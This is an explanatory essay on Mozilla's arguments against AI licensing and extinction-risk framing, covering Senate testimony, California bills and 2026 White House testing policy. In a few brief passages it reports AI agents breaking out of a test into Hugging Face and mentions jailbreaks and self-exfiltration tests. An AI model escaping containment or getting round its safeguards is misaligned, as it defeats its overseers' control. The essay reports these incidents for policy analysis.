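# Mozilla's critique of AI extinction-risk arguments and of concentrated power in AI

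## What did Mozilla say, and what was it answering?

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser, has argued since 2023 that a handful of companies hold too much power over artificial intelligence (AI). It also argues that these companies would gain more power from some of the rules that their leaders and others propose to prevent AI's gravest dangers. Mozilla set out this position publicly in the autumn of 2023, around the first international summit on AI safety. Mozilla wanted regulation, and in the week after the summit its president asked the United States Senate for binding rules on AI developers, including those who give their models away. He objected to one kind of rule, the government licence, and to the idea that only secrecy and corporate control can make AI safe.

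The Mozilla Foundation is a non-profit that owns companies, chiefly Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. Mark Surman joined in 2008 and, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*, spent over a decade building up the philanthropic side before becoming president of the whole group. Before joining, he worked for 15 years on projects that promoted the internet and open source as tools of social and economic development. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* says he led the creation of Mozilla.ai, a commercial research lab, and Mozilla Ventures, an investment fund. The foundation had already published a white paper on "trustworthy AI" in 2020, according to Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024) in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*. Mozilla therefore had a stake in the argument, because it builds and invests in the kind of AI that it asks governments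 not to obstruct.

### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk from AI, or extinction risk, is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. AI safety advocates are the researchers, organisations and companies that treat catastrophic or existential risk as a main reason for regulating AI. Some of them favour licensing, under which a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models. A licensing agency can block a product before it hurts anyone, whereas under most product law a court can make the company pay afterwards. The 2023 proposals mainly covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

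The other terms describe who has access to a model. A trained model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and nobody can run it without them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People can use a closed model only through its developer's own service or under the developer's control; AI News gives the frontier products of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. "Open-source AI" means that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system, which under strict definitions requires more than the weights. Mozilla's 2023 texts use these labels loosely, and "open source" in them often covers models that would not meet a strict definition.

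### The events of 2023

Surman was worried about concentrated power in AI before the extinction debate reached the Senate. In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, published in March 2023, Surman and Draief (2023) announced a community to develop open-source AI tools independently of the technology giants.

On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asked him for concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards, with tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control, and audits by independent experts. He told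 Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, rather than for what models could do at the time.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, rather than Altman, raised extinction at the hearing. He read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was. Altman first talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not answered the question. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

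Two further exchanges bear directly on what Mozilla wrote later. Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, and Altman replied that only a relatively small number of providers would be able to build models at the leading edge. He saw danger in that but also a benefit, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in front, and said: "We don't want to slow down open-source efforts." Open developers would still have to comply with some requirements, he added, because smaller models could also do great harm. Marcus, who supported an agency and licences, named another danger, regulatory capture, which is regulation that ends up serving the firms it was meant to restrain. He described rules so burdensome that only the big players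 could meet them. So the objection that Surman pressed in November was already on the Senate's record in May, from a supporter of licensing. (Altman's own emphasis shifted later. By May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".)

Ten days after the hearing, Surman told the news site Semafor that his worries about AI were "kind of boring" (Matsakis, 2023, *Mozilla’s Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*). He said companies were still releasing products to millions or billions of people without thinking about side effects, as social media companies had done. The imbalance between people's interests and those of the platforms worried him "much more than the fear of god-like AI". He granted that AI systems would be powerful, but said that a set of companies controlled them and that his immediate concern was "too much power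 being in the hands of too few players". He was ranking his worries, and the ranking doesn't show how likely he thought the more distant danger was.

In the same interview, Surman reduced trustworthy AI to agency and accountability. Agency means that people can steer a system, for example by telling YouTube's recommender to show them less violence. Accountability means that whoever deploys a system is responsible for the harm it does, such as a biased decision on a loan or a job. Both ideas apply most readily to harms that people can observe and trace to a deployer, which may explain why extinction fits his scheme poorly.

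On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released the best-known warning of the year. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta, then the largest company releasing open models, had not signed. The statement proposes no policy and does not mention licences or open models.

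Surman discussed regulation again that August in Tech Brew's *Mozilla Foundation president on regulating Big Tech and AI*. He called it "screamingly urgent" to rebalance the interests of society and technology companies, and he disagreed with people who thought it was too late. He argued that major technologies always start out unregulated because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. He did not expect a perfect law, and he wanted governments to start by hiring people who could regulate technology well.

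President Biden then issued an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November. Mozilla timed its letter for that week.

### The Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is short, and its signatories worded it so that people who disagreed with one another could sign. They begin by asking for openness, transparency and broad access to reduce "current and future harms". They concede that openly available models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They reply that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer. They give no examples to support this or their later claim that hasty regulation of the wrong kind has concentrated power and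 hurt competition.

The sharpest sentence in the letter is about "tight and proprietary control" of foundational AI models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. The signatories call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that such control is the only path to protection from society-scale harm. Because the sentence disputes only that this is the sole path, a person could accept it and still think that some models should remain closed, or that a government should test the most capable ones before release.

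What the signatories ask for is investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims:

- to speed up the understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research and shared knowledge;
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
- to lower the barriers for new entrants that want to build AI responsibly.

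The Joint Statement does not mention extinction, existential risk or licensing, and it accuses no company. Its closest reference to extinction is the phrase "society-scale harm", which resembles, perhaps on purpose, the "societal-scale risks" in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction warning. Anyone who cites the letter as a rebuttal of that warning is reading into it a claim its signatories did not make.

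The letter's unusual mix of signatories included people with a commercial interest in open AI, such as Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, three people from the French open-model developer Mistral AI, and Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also included persistent critics of the technology industry, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Deborah Raji of UC Berkeley and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. France's minister for digital affairs and his Taiwanese counterpart signed too, as did the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier. None of the 82 names displayed on Mozilla's page is listed as affiliated with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The signatories acknowledged that they had different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so the letter isn't evidence that they agreed on any particular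 rule. It had more than 1,500 signatures within about a week, and Mozilla's page later showed 1,821.

### "A Third Way on AI"

*A Third Way on AI*, a blog post of 7 November 2023, links extinction fears to the fate of open source. Surman wrote it with Camille François of Columbia University, whose name is also first on the Joint Statement. They complain that the news had presented a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear". They put themselves in a third camp of foundations, think tanks, researchers and activists who had spent years working on the practical risks and benefits of AI, and they recommend well-designed regulation, open markets and open source.

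They liked the executive order because it balanced present risks against the exploration of "longer-term, more speculative risks". They thought the summit had begun from existential concerns and welcomed some later reframing, but they disliked its emphasis on self-regulation by AI companies, which they did not count as governance, and its "nods" towards licensing large language models, the kind of AI that underlies ChatGPT. Quoting the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, they wrote that licensing would only "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". They also listed existing ties between newer AI laboratories and older, larger companies: Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google owned DeepMind.

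Late in the post, Surman and François make their central accusation, that a major threat to open-source AI is emerging because "some use the fear of existential risk to propose approaches" that would end it. They don't name anyone, but in the dated copy on the company's blog, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), the word "approaches" links to Fortune's coverage of Altman's Senate testimony, so he is evidently one of the people they meant. The accusation fits him awkwardly, given what he had told Senator Welch about open source. Surman and François could reply that a licence can have an effect its sponsor disclaims, but they don't make that argument in the post.

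The verb "use" is also ambiguous, because a person can use a fear that he sincerely holds. The post doesn't claim that AI companies invented the danger or don't believe in it, so that stronger charge should not be attributed to Mozilla. Surman and François call the fears "speculative" and object to "rushing" to shut down open source because of them. But they also write that AI's longer-term risks "are still emerging and being explored", without calling them unreal. They admit that companies can twist open source to consolidate their power, and they ask for time to work out what responsible release would involve.

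### The Senate submission

A day later Surman sent written evidence to a Senate forum on privacy and liability, one of the AI Insight Forums led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Most of its five pages concern those two subjects. In *AI Insight Forum*, Surman (2023) uses "Regulation is necessary" as his first heading and asks Congress to move swiftly but with care. He fears "regulatory moats around the biggest players". For example, he says restrictive licensing would tilt the odds against small firms, start-ups and open-source developers, and turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". That page links to Altman's written testimony from May.

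He writes that his argument does not exempt small firms or open-source developers from oversight or binding rules, and that they too should act responsibly and reduce the risks of what they release. He asks for a proportionate approach to liability, so that fear of lawsuits does not stop public-interest projects, and he distinguishes a small non-profit from a large company that releases open models as part of its business strategy. He also warns senators that some companies use talk of openness as a "facade", which could apply to several of the firms whose staff had signed the Joint Statement the week before.

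The submission does not mention extinction. Surman comes closest in his recommendations, where he accepts minimum criteria of responsible release for every project, open or not, but rejects "effectively banning open source approaches due to hypothetical future harms". "Hypothetical" is a sceptical word, like "speculative" the day before, but it describes the state of the evidence, and Surman does not argue that the harms cannot happen. He also writes that openness is a spectrum, and that open and closed AI can exist side by side and even help each other.

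Surman has kept to the main points of this position. In a June 2026 Fortune article, Surman (2026) called for a coalition of middle powers to build open-source AI outside the control of Silicon Valley and China's laboratories. Mozilla also signed a joint letter that year, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which repeats the claims that closed models are not inherently safe and that concentrating advanced AI in a few of them adds to the danger. Its backers included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia itself, whereas Surman had made the case on behalf of small developers.

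## Would licensing and extinction warnings entrench the leading labs?

Surman feared that rules meant to prevent extinction would leave a few companies in charge of AI. In none of the 2023 texts does he set out the whole chain of reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Warnings of extinction make drastic rules seem justified.
2. The incumbents, meaning the few companies that already lead the market, help to write the rules.
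3. The rules take the form of licences, which cost a small firm about as much as a large one and which the government grants to only a few.
4. Open developers cannot meet the conditions, because they cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it.
5. Power over AI concentrates in the companies that hold licences.

Mozilla makes some of this argument itself and takes the rest from others. Surman and François drew the link from fear to rules in their blog post, as an accusation. Surman told the Senate that "stakeholders" were pushing for regulation that would exempt them or lock in their market position, which accuses them of lobbying for rules but not of drafting them. He didn't explain how licensing would hurt small firms, though Marcus's point about burdensome rules at the May hearing suggests how it could. Surman made the point about later use in a 2024 interview about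 a California bill. Surman and François quoted Kapoor and Narayanan for the conclusion that licensing concentrates power.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) opposed what they called non-proliferation, which would let only licensed organisations build the most advanced models. They argued first that governments could not enforce it. Malicious developers would ignore the licensing requirement, so officials would have to monitor data centres, and the surveillance would have to grow harsher as training got cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that a developer could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, for less than $1 million. They thought licensing would delay the spread of advanced models by a few years at most.

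Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would cause harm by leaving advanced AI to a handful of companies. Thousands of apps would share one model's security flaws, and a job applicant might face the same automated rejection from every employer. A few providers would decide what speech is acceptable and sway opinions on a huge scale. They added that the lobbying for licences could itself count as regulatory capture.

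These two arguments are in tension. If anyone can train a capable model cheaply and ignore the law, licences will not leave a handful of companies in control. Both can be true only if licences stop the law-abiding (universities, start-ups, non-profits) while criminals carry on. That worry is coherent and close to Mozilla's, but Kapoor and Narayanan did not spell it out. They also allowed that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more feasible, which is what OpenAI and others had proposed.

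### Do extinction warnings do the work that critics say?

AI safety advocates usually reply that a warning can be true no matter who gains from it. This is logically right, but it has less force when the evidence is largely expert opinion, because the experts' interests then affect how far to trust them. Chief executives with a market to defend signed the May 2023 extinction statement, but so did academics with no AI company to protect. The same caution applies to Mozilla, which invests in open AI. Most of its revenue has come from its agreement with Google, as Surman told Hendrix (2024) in *A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla*.

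Groups other than AI companies also wanted licences. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice backed a tiered federal licensing regime similar to one that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. They wanted it to cover present harms as well as catastrophic threats, and called the choice between the two a false one.

Many critics believe that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society,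 or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, and participants worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that extinction warnings don't distract the public from other worries, but they cannot show how the warnings affect lawmakers. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, whereas a legislature has a limited number of hearings, staff and votes. Lobbyists also work on its members for months, while the experiments showed people only a few headlines. Mozilla's charge also differs from the distraction claim, because a warning could make people readier to accept licensing without reducing their other worries.

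### What the licensing advocates proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed early case for licences. Surman's Senate submission links to it on the page where he complains of stakeholders seeking to lock in their position. His suspicion about who was shaping the rules had some basis, since seven of the paper's 24 listed authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. According to a note in the paper, however, listed authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim.

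Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other AI. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties so that regulators know what companies are building, and ways to make companies comply. The strictest way they considered was to require a licence for wide deployment, much like the approval a drug company needs to sell a medicine, and perhaps also for development. They thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They wrote that such measures could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

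They did not propose a cap on the number of licences. Any developer that met the standards would get one, so licensing would leave only a few developers, as the entrenchment argument claims, only if the standards were hard to meet or the regulator's conduct kept others out.

On competition, they conceded much of Mozilla's point. They wrote that licensing "could have the effect of centralizing power with the companies licensed" to build the most capable systems. They wanted governments to be able to stop abuses of market dominance, support wide access to low-risk AI, and subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs. They also named regulatory capture as an ongoing risk, because regulators need expertise that sits inside the companies. To address this, they proposed designing institutions that limit private influence and consulting academics and civil society first. The Centre for Long-Term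 Resilience, where one of the lead authors worked, wrote in a post that industry had "a clear conflict of interest" in setting the terms of regulation, but that some form of frontier licensing would probably still be needed.

Both sides saw the danger but disagreed about whether governments could manage it. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes its remedies only briefly, and a legislature would have to enact them against the wishes of the companies they restrain. Surman had reason to doubt that they would get through the legislature intact. His criticism was weaker if he meant that the people proposing licences had ignored the problem.

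### What a fixed cost does, and what a threshold changes

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a licence costs every firm $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that brings in $50 million, but only 0.05% for one that brings in $10 billion. The smaller firm may therefore leave the market or never enter it.

Whether licensing would entrench the leading labs depends on whom the rule covers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than about 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. They chose computing power as the measure partly because it tracks a developer's ability to pay, and they wanted a clear exemption so that small and academic developers would not doubt whether the rule applied to them.

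| Illustrative firm | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if it covers only runs above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer training modest models | $50 million | 10% of revenue | nothing |
| Challenger training a $100 million model with investors' money | $50 million | 10% of revenue | 10% of revenue |
| Incumbent | $10 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |

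The threshold spares small developers the burden of licensing, but not the firms that might challenge the incumbents at the frontier. For a challenger that has already raised $100 million for a training run, however, compliance adds only 5% to the cost, so computing is a far higher barrier than paperwork. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms make them, a concentration that developed without any licensing requirement.

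The calculation leaves out two things that support Mozilla's argument. The first is delay. If the challenger spends $10 million a month and waits six months for permission, the wait costs it $60 million, and a rival with other products to sell can bear that more easily. The second is that a fixed threshold covers cheaper runs as the price of computing falls. If the price fell by three quarters, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $25 million, and a $5 million compliance cost would add 20%. Better algorithms also let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing, so a regulator concerned about safety will want to lower the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues discussed lowering it by formula. A tenfold cut would have covered runs costing about $10 million at 2023 prices, and the same compliance cost would have added 50%.

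They also saw that someone could take an open model from below the line and train it further until it crossed. As one possible solution, they suggested minimal requirements on the open release of models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Open developers would then face rules at a scale where closed developers faced none. The reply about thresholds is therefore strong for a university lab or a small application company, but weaker for an ambitious open developer. Some critics of licensing made the opposite objection, that it does too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes licensing alone as insufficient, especially if it applies only above a certain scale of capabilities.

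Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence on how compliance costs affect a market. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology suppliers for advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers, the category that regulators watched most closely. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied about 4 million apps in Google's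 store and estimated that the regulation drove out about a third of them and halved the entry of new apps.

These findings support the claim that a well-meant rule can hurt small firms more than large ones. They apply only partly to frontier licensing, because the GDPR covers businesses of almost every size and requires no licence. The GDPR resembles the third column of the table more than the fourth.

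### Open developers and the California bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best test of who wanted safety rules and who fought them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, submit to audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued them, but they would not have needed a licence.

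Surman told Hendrix that the bill's intent was good and that it raised many of the right questions about safety. He liked its plan for a public computing cluster. But he objected that it asked developers to predict how people might use their models and to answer for that use. In open source, he said, the developers are "often a community or a small group of researchers". Under recent amendments, someone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model would not be liable, but he was not sure the amendments went far enough.

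Supporters could answer that no small community was spending $100 million on a training run, and that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled. A narrower version of Surman's objection still holds. If someone spent less than $10 million adapting an open model, the original developer, not the adapter, was responsible for the adapted version, even though it could neither see nor stop the changes. The developer of a closed model can at least monitor its customers and cut them off.

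OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though the entrenchment argument would suggest that they should have welcomed it as protection from competitors. Anthropic first asked for changes and then, in August 2024, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security.

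Safety advocates reasonably emphasise this record, but it isn't conclusive. Meta had open models to protect. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, and a company can fight a state bill that exposes it to lawsuits while still favouring a federal licence it expects to obtain easily. The episode does refute the simple claim that large AI companies welcome safety regulation because it hurts their rivals more.

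California's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so that the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million a year. Those companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies meet state requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. After he signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta spoke favourably of it.

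The revenue test deals with the ageing threshold, because a firm with $50 million in income avoids the heaviest duties however cheap computing becomes. Surman's 2024 objection also applies less to SB 53, which mostly asks developers to disclose what they do and does not make them liable for what others do with their models. An incumbent might still prefer this law to SB 1047 because it costs little to comply with. That would be a sign that the law is weak, which is a different fault from the one Mozilla predicted.

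### The White House framework of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Washington had placed the burden on the leading closed companies. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing of powerful models before release, and officials briefed AI companies on the details on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the testing would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models.

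*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework asks for testing only of closed American models that show state-of-the-art hacking ability on performance benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. The testing is voluntary, but industry executives thought it risky to skip, and OpenAI had delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the executive order allows the government access to a model in the 30 days before release.

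This contradicts the 2023 prediction about who would bear the burden. A government acted on fears of dangerous AI, but it imposed delay and scrutiny on the companies that were supposed to benefit and left their American open rivals alone. However, Surman's warning to the Senate was about licences, and the framework is not a licence, so it cannot show what one would have done. The campaign for open models may also have helped produce the exemption, in which case the prediction failed partly because people heeded it. The exemption also favours some large developers, since Ramkumar names Nvidia among the makers of open-weight models that it spares.

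One part of the entrenchment argument fits the episode well, because officials discussed the rules privately with the companies concerned and the public learned of the rules from unnamed sources. The administration had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The exemption may not last, or may already have ended. Nine days after the August meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The text is unpublished, so it is unclear whether officials made that change.

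Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a further set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Policy in late 2026 is closer to the self-regulation Surman and François complained about in 2023 than to the licensing they feared. The software industry is not treating access to open models as secure. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve it, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

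## What does Mozilla propose instead, and would it spread power?

Mozilla wants to make AI safer through accountability, competition and openness, and it expects each of them to reduce the leading companies' power over the market. It has never set these out as a single plan, though Surman's November 2023 submission to the Senate comes closest. In it, he discusses in detail who should be responsible for harm, says little about competition and is optimistic about openness.

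### Who answers when a chatbot does harm

Surman explains his liability proposal with a hypothetical company that provides mental health services. The company fine-tunes a leading lab's pre-trained model (trains it further for its own purpose) and offers it as a chatbot to people who are struggling. The chatbot gives advice that harms a user, and Surman asks whether the lab or the company should be liable. He links to the real case of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave dieting tips to people seeking help.

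His answer depends on where the fault began and who could best have prevented it. If the chatbot invented a medical fact, the lab is usually better placed to reduce the problem, because a tendency to make things up comes from the model's original training and the company can only soften it. If the advice would have been harmless to most people, but the company offered it to patients with eating disorders without testing the chatbot on the questions they ask, the risk comes from the setting, which the company chose and the lab may never have heard of.

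Shared liability should make AI safer because a lab that expects to pay for defects in its customers' products has a reason to fix them before release. Surman was therefore sceptical of proposals to regulate only the businesses that deploy AI to the public. But an injured user cannot tell whether the lab or the business deploying its AI was at fault. Surman wanted regulation to help people discover and report harm, trace its root causes, and hold those responsible accountable for fixing them. He acknowledged that tracing causes inside today's models would require technical advances.

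This is in tension with his later objection that California's SB 1047 made developers responsible for how other people use their models. The two positions are consistent if a developer is liable for defects in the model but not for uses that someone else chose. That distinction is hard to apply when a user removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, because one could argue that safeguards so easy to remove are a defect.

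Liability also deters only the harms that a company could afford to pay for. A firm worth $10 billion would lose everything in a $10 billion disaster, and could lose no more in one a hundred times worse. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Surman does not suggest that lawsuits would prevent extinction. Anyone who takes that danger seriously will also want some check before release.

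### Competition

Surman asks Congress to enforce existing competition rules, and he thinks open source does the most good alongside strong rules against anti-competitive practices. Antitrust enforcement usually comes late, since an agency has to show that a company has already abused its position, and the case can take years. Legislators can instead set rules in advance, as the European Union did with its Digital Markets Act. Among other things, the act requires the largest platforms to let phone users choose their browser, which is in Mozilla's interest as the maker of Firefox. Surman proposes nothing this specific to the senators, but a comparable rule for AI might forbid a cloud company from giving its own models better access to computing than it sells to rivals.

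Competition can promote safety by giving customers somewhere else to go if a supplier is careless. But it can also make companies hurry. In *Open (For Business)*, a critique of the claims companies make for open AI, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) describe "toxic competition" in which AI firms release models commercially before they are ready. They blame this on the industry's concentration, but it isn't obvious that companies would rush less if they had more rivals.

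Surman also wants a federal privacy law, partly because personal data gives companies a competitive advantage in building models, which encourages them to collect more of it. He presents Europe's GDPR as a foundation for AI rules. A privacy law may be worth having, but Google and Facebook gained market share after the GDPR took effect, so Mozilla cannot assume that such a law would also spread power.

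### Openness as inspection and as a way in

Mozilla expects two benefits from openness. Outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults, and newcomers can build on it without paying for the original training or tying themselves to one supplier. As an example of inspection, Surman cites researchers who used open models to develop a method of testing language models' safety filters. The method also worked on popular closed chatbots, so it exposed a weakness that the companies could then repair, but it could equally be used to attack those chatbots.

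Widder and colleagues agree that openness can help auditors, but note that someone still has to do the auditing. Their example is the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, open-source encryption software that protected about two-thirds of the world's websites. Anyone could have read the code, but the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw went unnoticed partly because nobody had paid for thorough checks. They expect AI to be harder to audit, because nobody can predict a large model's behaviour from its code, documentation and data alone. Mozilla's proposal therefore needs money for inspectors as well as permission to inspect, and the signatories of the 2023 Joint Statement did ask for investment in independent research.

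Mozilla's side got a better example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face could not assess and contain the intrusion with closed American models and turned to a Chinese open-weight model for help, according to *Openness as Antidote*, from Columbia IGP, the Columbia University institute that works with Mozilla on openness. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run under its own rules.

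### A scale of openness

Mozilla has since tried to fix its loose use of "open". In February 2024, it and the Columbia institute brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners to work out what the word should mean for large general-purpose models. The resulting paper, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. François and her co-authors, who include Surman and Yann LeCun, break an AI system into components such as data, code, weights and documentation, and ask how open each one is.

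Suppose two developers release their models' weights, but only one also publishes the training data and code. Journalists may call both models open, and a start-up can run and adapt either one. But a researcher can trace a bias to its source only in the model whose training data she can read.

The framework also changes how one judges safety. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, his summary of the article, Surman writes that a model's risk depends not only on its weights but also on where people deploy it and on the safeguards, moderation and governance around it. The mental health chatbot shows why this is sensible, since the same model is safer in a service that spots signs of crisis and passes the user to a human counsellor. But anyone who downloads the weights can build their own system around them, including one with no safeguards, so the developer cannot assess every such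 system in advance.

François and her co-authors deliberately list no requirements for openness, and their framework doesn't prescribe a correct level of it. The framework helps a regulator describe a release precisely, but the regulator must still decide whether to allow it.

### From extinction to ownership

By 2026 Mozilla was putting much less effort into answering fears of extinction. In *Owners, not renters*, a strategy post from January 2026, it warns of a world in which people rent intelligence from a landlord who can change the terms at any time, and does not mention extinction. Mozilla uses its own history as a model for resistance. Internet Explorer had 95% of the browser market 25 years ago, and Firefox helped cut that to 55% within a few years.

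That history is less encouraging than it sounds. The American government was also pursuing an antitrust case against Microsoft in those years, so Firefox did not have to weaken Microsoft's dominance alone. And the most popular browser today is Google's Chrome, which is built largely on open-source code, so openness did not stop another large company from taking Microsoft's place.

Surman (2026) stated the new emphasis in *Mozilla President*, the June Fortune essay that proposed a coalition of middle powers. In his view, the most important issues are control of AI's underlying infrastructure and the values that this infrastructure protects. As evidence, he cited the American government's recent suspension of access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, and wrote that the suspension had "unnerved governments and companies around the world".

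The suspension did happen, but it was more complicated than his one sentence suggests. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official who confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

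Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak it knew of narrow and objected to the recall. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

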